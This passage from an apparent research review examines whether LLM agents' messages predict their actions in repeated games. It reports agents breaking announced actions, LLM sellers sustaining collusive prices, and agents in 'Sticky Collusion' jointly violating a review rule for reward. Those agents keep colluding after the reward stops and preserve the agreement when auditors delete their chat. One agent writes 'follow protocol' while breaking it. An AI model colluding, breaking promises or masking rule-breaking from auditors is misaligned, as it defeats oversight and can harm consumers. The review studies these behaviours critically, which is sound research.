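| Unrelated text, labeled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| Agent's own message, labeled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labeled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |

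Both the content of a message and the label identifying its sender affected Qwen. A real message steadied its behavior by 21 points more than statements such as "The sky is blue" under the same label. Qwen's own messages had as much effect as its partner's when they were labeled as coming from the partner. Unrelated text steadied Falcon's behavior as much as a real message did, as long as the label did not attribute the text to the partner.

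Messages over a whole game cut Granite's rate of change by 74 points, but removing only the latest message in a replay hardly affected its behavior. The replay kept the earlier rounds, which already contained messages and steady play, so Granite's steadiness probably came from that accumulated history. This is indirect evidence that repeated talk matters, since the experiment did not vary how often the agents could talk.

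Lorè and colleagues also examined the internal states of Qwen and Falcon in the prisoner's dilemma. They computed the average difference between a model's internal state after a message about mutual benefit and its state after a self-interested one, then removed that component whenever the agent chose an action. Removing it at one layer raised Qwen's rate of change from 6 to 70 percent. Qwen's steadiness evidently depended on this component, although the researchers did not check whether removing a random component of the same size would have a similar effect.

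None of this shows that the agents became more truthful. The prompt told them not to reveal their actions in their messages, so they made few if any announcements that they could keep or break. Steady behavior isn't evidence of truthfulness either, because an agent can write about mutual benefit and defect in every round.

### A visible record of past follow-through

If agents can see who kept their word, they should trust honest agents more and liars less. Shi and colleagues gave their agents this record as trust scores and short assessments that went into each new plan.

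Broken announcements became less common in several games. In Weakest Link, they fell from 72 to 10 percent for Llama and from 57 to 11 percent for GPT-5.2. In the Tragedy of the Commons, they fell from 95 to 41 percent for Claude. But Llama kept breaking 83 to 91 percent of its announcements in Public Goods, and GPT-5.2 became less reliable over time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. These results directly compare promises with actions, but agents could see the record of past announcements in all the study's main conditions. The agents might therefore have become more honest because they learned the game, not because they could see the record. Hiding past announcements from some groups would separate these explanations.

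Listeners also seem to compare a message with the partner's last action. In the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, Granite and Gemma were more likely to change their own action when the partner's message seemed at odds with what the partner had just done. After the partner had cooperated, Granite was about 20 points more likely to change its action if the message was self-interested than if it was about mutual benefit. After the partner had defected, it was 13 points less likely to. The message strongly affected Falcon only after cooperation, by about 40 points. The experiment again measured whether a model changed its action, so it does not show which message the model believed.

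### Agreements held in memory

An agreement can guide later rounds only if something preserves it. *Sticky Collusion* (October 2026) tests how changing the agents' memory, partners or incentives affects collusion that has already begun.

In the main game, two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, exchange evidence and then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters and messages are limited to 200, so the only permitted verdict is to reject. However, agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and accepting usually earns more. The study counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. This is a joint breach of a rule and, unlike collusion in a market, involves no customers who could be harmed.

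The researcher let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the history. The software started several continuations from each saved history that differed in one respect. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
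|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |

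Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start collusion but not to maintain it. When one agent lost its memory and the reward stopped, the other still accepted work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts, while the agent that had lost its memory never did. If the reward continued, the pair often began colluding again. Within five episodes, collusion returned in 13 of 15 Gemini runs that kept one colluder, but in only 4 of 15 with two fresh agents. For GPT-6-Luna, it returned in 15 of 30 runs with one colluder and 2 of 15 with two fresh agents. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded again in both cases.

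The former colluders did not repeat these habits blindly. When the researcher let complete logs through the channel and planted faulty work, they accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Whether the habits persisted also depended on the task. In a small test with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna that rewards had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25.

Only 9 of the 45 saved histories began with an explicit agreement in the chat. In the others, the agents relaxed the rule without telling each other. Deleting the chat reduced collusion to 22 percent in the ten Gemini histories without an agreement, but collusion stayed at 96 percent in the five that had one. The study suggests that agents had repeated the agreement elsewhere, such as in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. An auditor who deletes the messages may therefore leave the agreement in force.

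The study cannot show how often agents keep such agreements, because it saved only histories in which collusion had formed, which excludes agreements that the agents made and then ignored. It includes one direct test of honesty, about past conduct rather than future plans. An auditor asked colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they answered "no". The agents had accepted the work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but they answered the auditor truthfully every time.

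The market pilots are harder to interpret. Five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents played the pricing game of Fish and colleagues for 30 rounds. The agents kept notes as memory but could not message each other. Three pairs settled in what the study defined as a collusive band, from about 1.70 (halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices) to about 2.32 (20 percent above the monopoly price). Each of these three markets then continued for ten more rounds under three conditions, giving 30 rounds per condition across the three markets. Both firms priced within the band in all 30 rounds when both kept their memories, in 9 when a fresh agent replaced one firm, and in 1 when fresh agents replaced both.

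Remembered experience clearly helped the firms stay at their shared price. But they had never made a promise, so the pilot is little evidence of whether agents remember and keep one. Losing the memory did not restore competition, because the fresh firms started above the monopoly price and left the band at the top. We cannot tell from the pilot whether memory also kept prices above the Nash level.

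In a second pilot, with LLM buyers and sellers, erasing the sellers' memories had no effect because the sellers read the last price in the public trading record and matched it. A price agreement could persist in the same way even if no agent remembered making it.

### Messages that name a price or an action

"I will charge 1.93" is likely to predict an agent's price better than "let's stay firm", because it rules out more prices and an observer can check it. Wu and colleagues' pricing experiment is consistent with this, but it cannot show whether naming a price made prices steadier or steadier prices led agents to name one.

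An announcement can be precise and still be false. The agents in Shi and colleagues' study named an exact action every time but often took a different one. A message can also affect the listener without naming an action, as Qwen's response to its partner's messages shows.

A proper test would vary only the wording. Some sellers would announce a price of 1.93, some would promise to keep prices high, and some would see a neutral line containing the number 1.93. The neutral line is necessary because models sometimes copy a number from the prompt. If sellers who announced 1.93 charged it more often than the others, even after controlling for their previous prices, the specific promise would be informative.

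### Same or different models

Copies of one model may interpret a message the same way, which should make coordination easier. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a difference in size alone did not prevent high prices. A model with 32 billion parameters and a related one with 14 billion charged 1.78 on average, close to the 1.80 that two large models charged, but they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In the run described in the paper, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed.

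Pairing the large model with an older kind of pricing program, which learns by trial and error, prevented stable prices. When the program continued to learn, the lowest final price averaged 1.58, the same as for the sellers with unequal information. The paper concludes that the pairing disrupts collusion entirely, but it describes those sellers' collusion as only weakened. The program cannot read messages, so a promise from the LLM would have no effect on it.

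Agents from different developers can sustain joint misconduct. In *Sticky Collusion*, when a fresh agent running a different model replaced one colluder and rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. DeepSeek newcomers joined in most readily.

Shi and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on promises. Their GPT-5.2 agents broke far fewer announcements when grouped with Claude agents than when grouped with copies of themselves. Mixing models in a group can therefore make announcements more reliable.

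### Instructions and pressure

A prompt can change what agents do, what they say, or both. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* instructed two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid colluding, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, close to the cost of 1. The sellers sent no messages, so this result does not show whether the instruction also changes how well their words match their prices. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, pressure from a CEO raised both asking prices and signs of coordination among sellers, but it could have caused each separately.

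Agents also respond differently to the same warning. In *Sticky Collusion*, an unexplained penalty of 10 points for each improper acceptance had no significant effect. Adding an audit message that named the violation cut collusion to 19 percent for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 percent for DeepSeek and 86 percent for Gemini.

One DeepSeek agent's reasoning shows why an auditor should look for the intended action rather than reassuring language. After learning that the rewards had ended, the agent wrote that it would "still follow protocol. Accept." It did accept, although the protocol required it to reject, so a reader who relied on the words "follow protocol" would have predicted the wrong action.

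### How strong the evidence is

The last column rates the evidence that each condition makes statements better predict the speaker's own actions. A condition can have a large effect on prices and still get a low rating.

| Condition | Expected effect | Evidence | Strength for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from cheating | Less reason to break a promise | Shi and colleagues and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* compare promises with actions | Moderate |
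| No known last round | Future profits protect promises | The LLM studies of promises did not vary this | Untested |
| Equal patience and information | Both sellers can afford to keep a promise | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices only; profits for GPT-5-mini point the other way | Untested |
| Few sellers | Each has more to lose by cheating | Prices fall beyond three sellers; promise-breaking in single-round games hardly changes | Weak |
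| Repeated chances to talk | Agents can renew and repair agreements | Lorè and colleagues measure steadiness, not truthfulness; human sellers did better with frequent talk | Weak |
| Visible record of follow-through | Lying costs credibility | Honesty rises in some of Shi and colleagues' games, with no comparison group | Weak to moderate |
| Memory of an agreement | An old promise can govern later actions | *Sticky Collusion* shows that joint conduct persists, but includes no failed agreements | Weak |
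| Named price or action | A narrower, checkable forecast | Prices vary less after specific agreements, but the cause is unclear | Weak |
| Same model | Agents read messages alike | Mixing models changes honesty, sometimes for the better | Moderate that it matters, unclear in which direction |
| Instructions or pressure | Changes words, actions or both | Large effects on prices and conduct | Untested |
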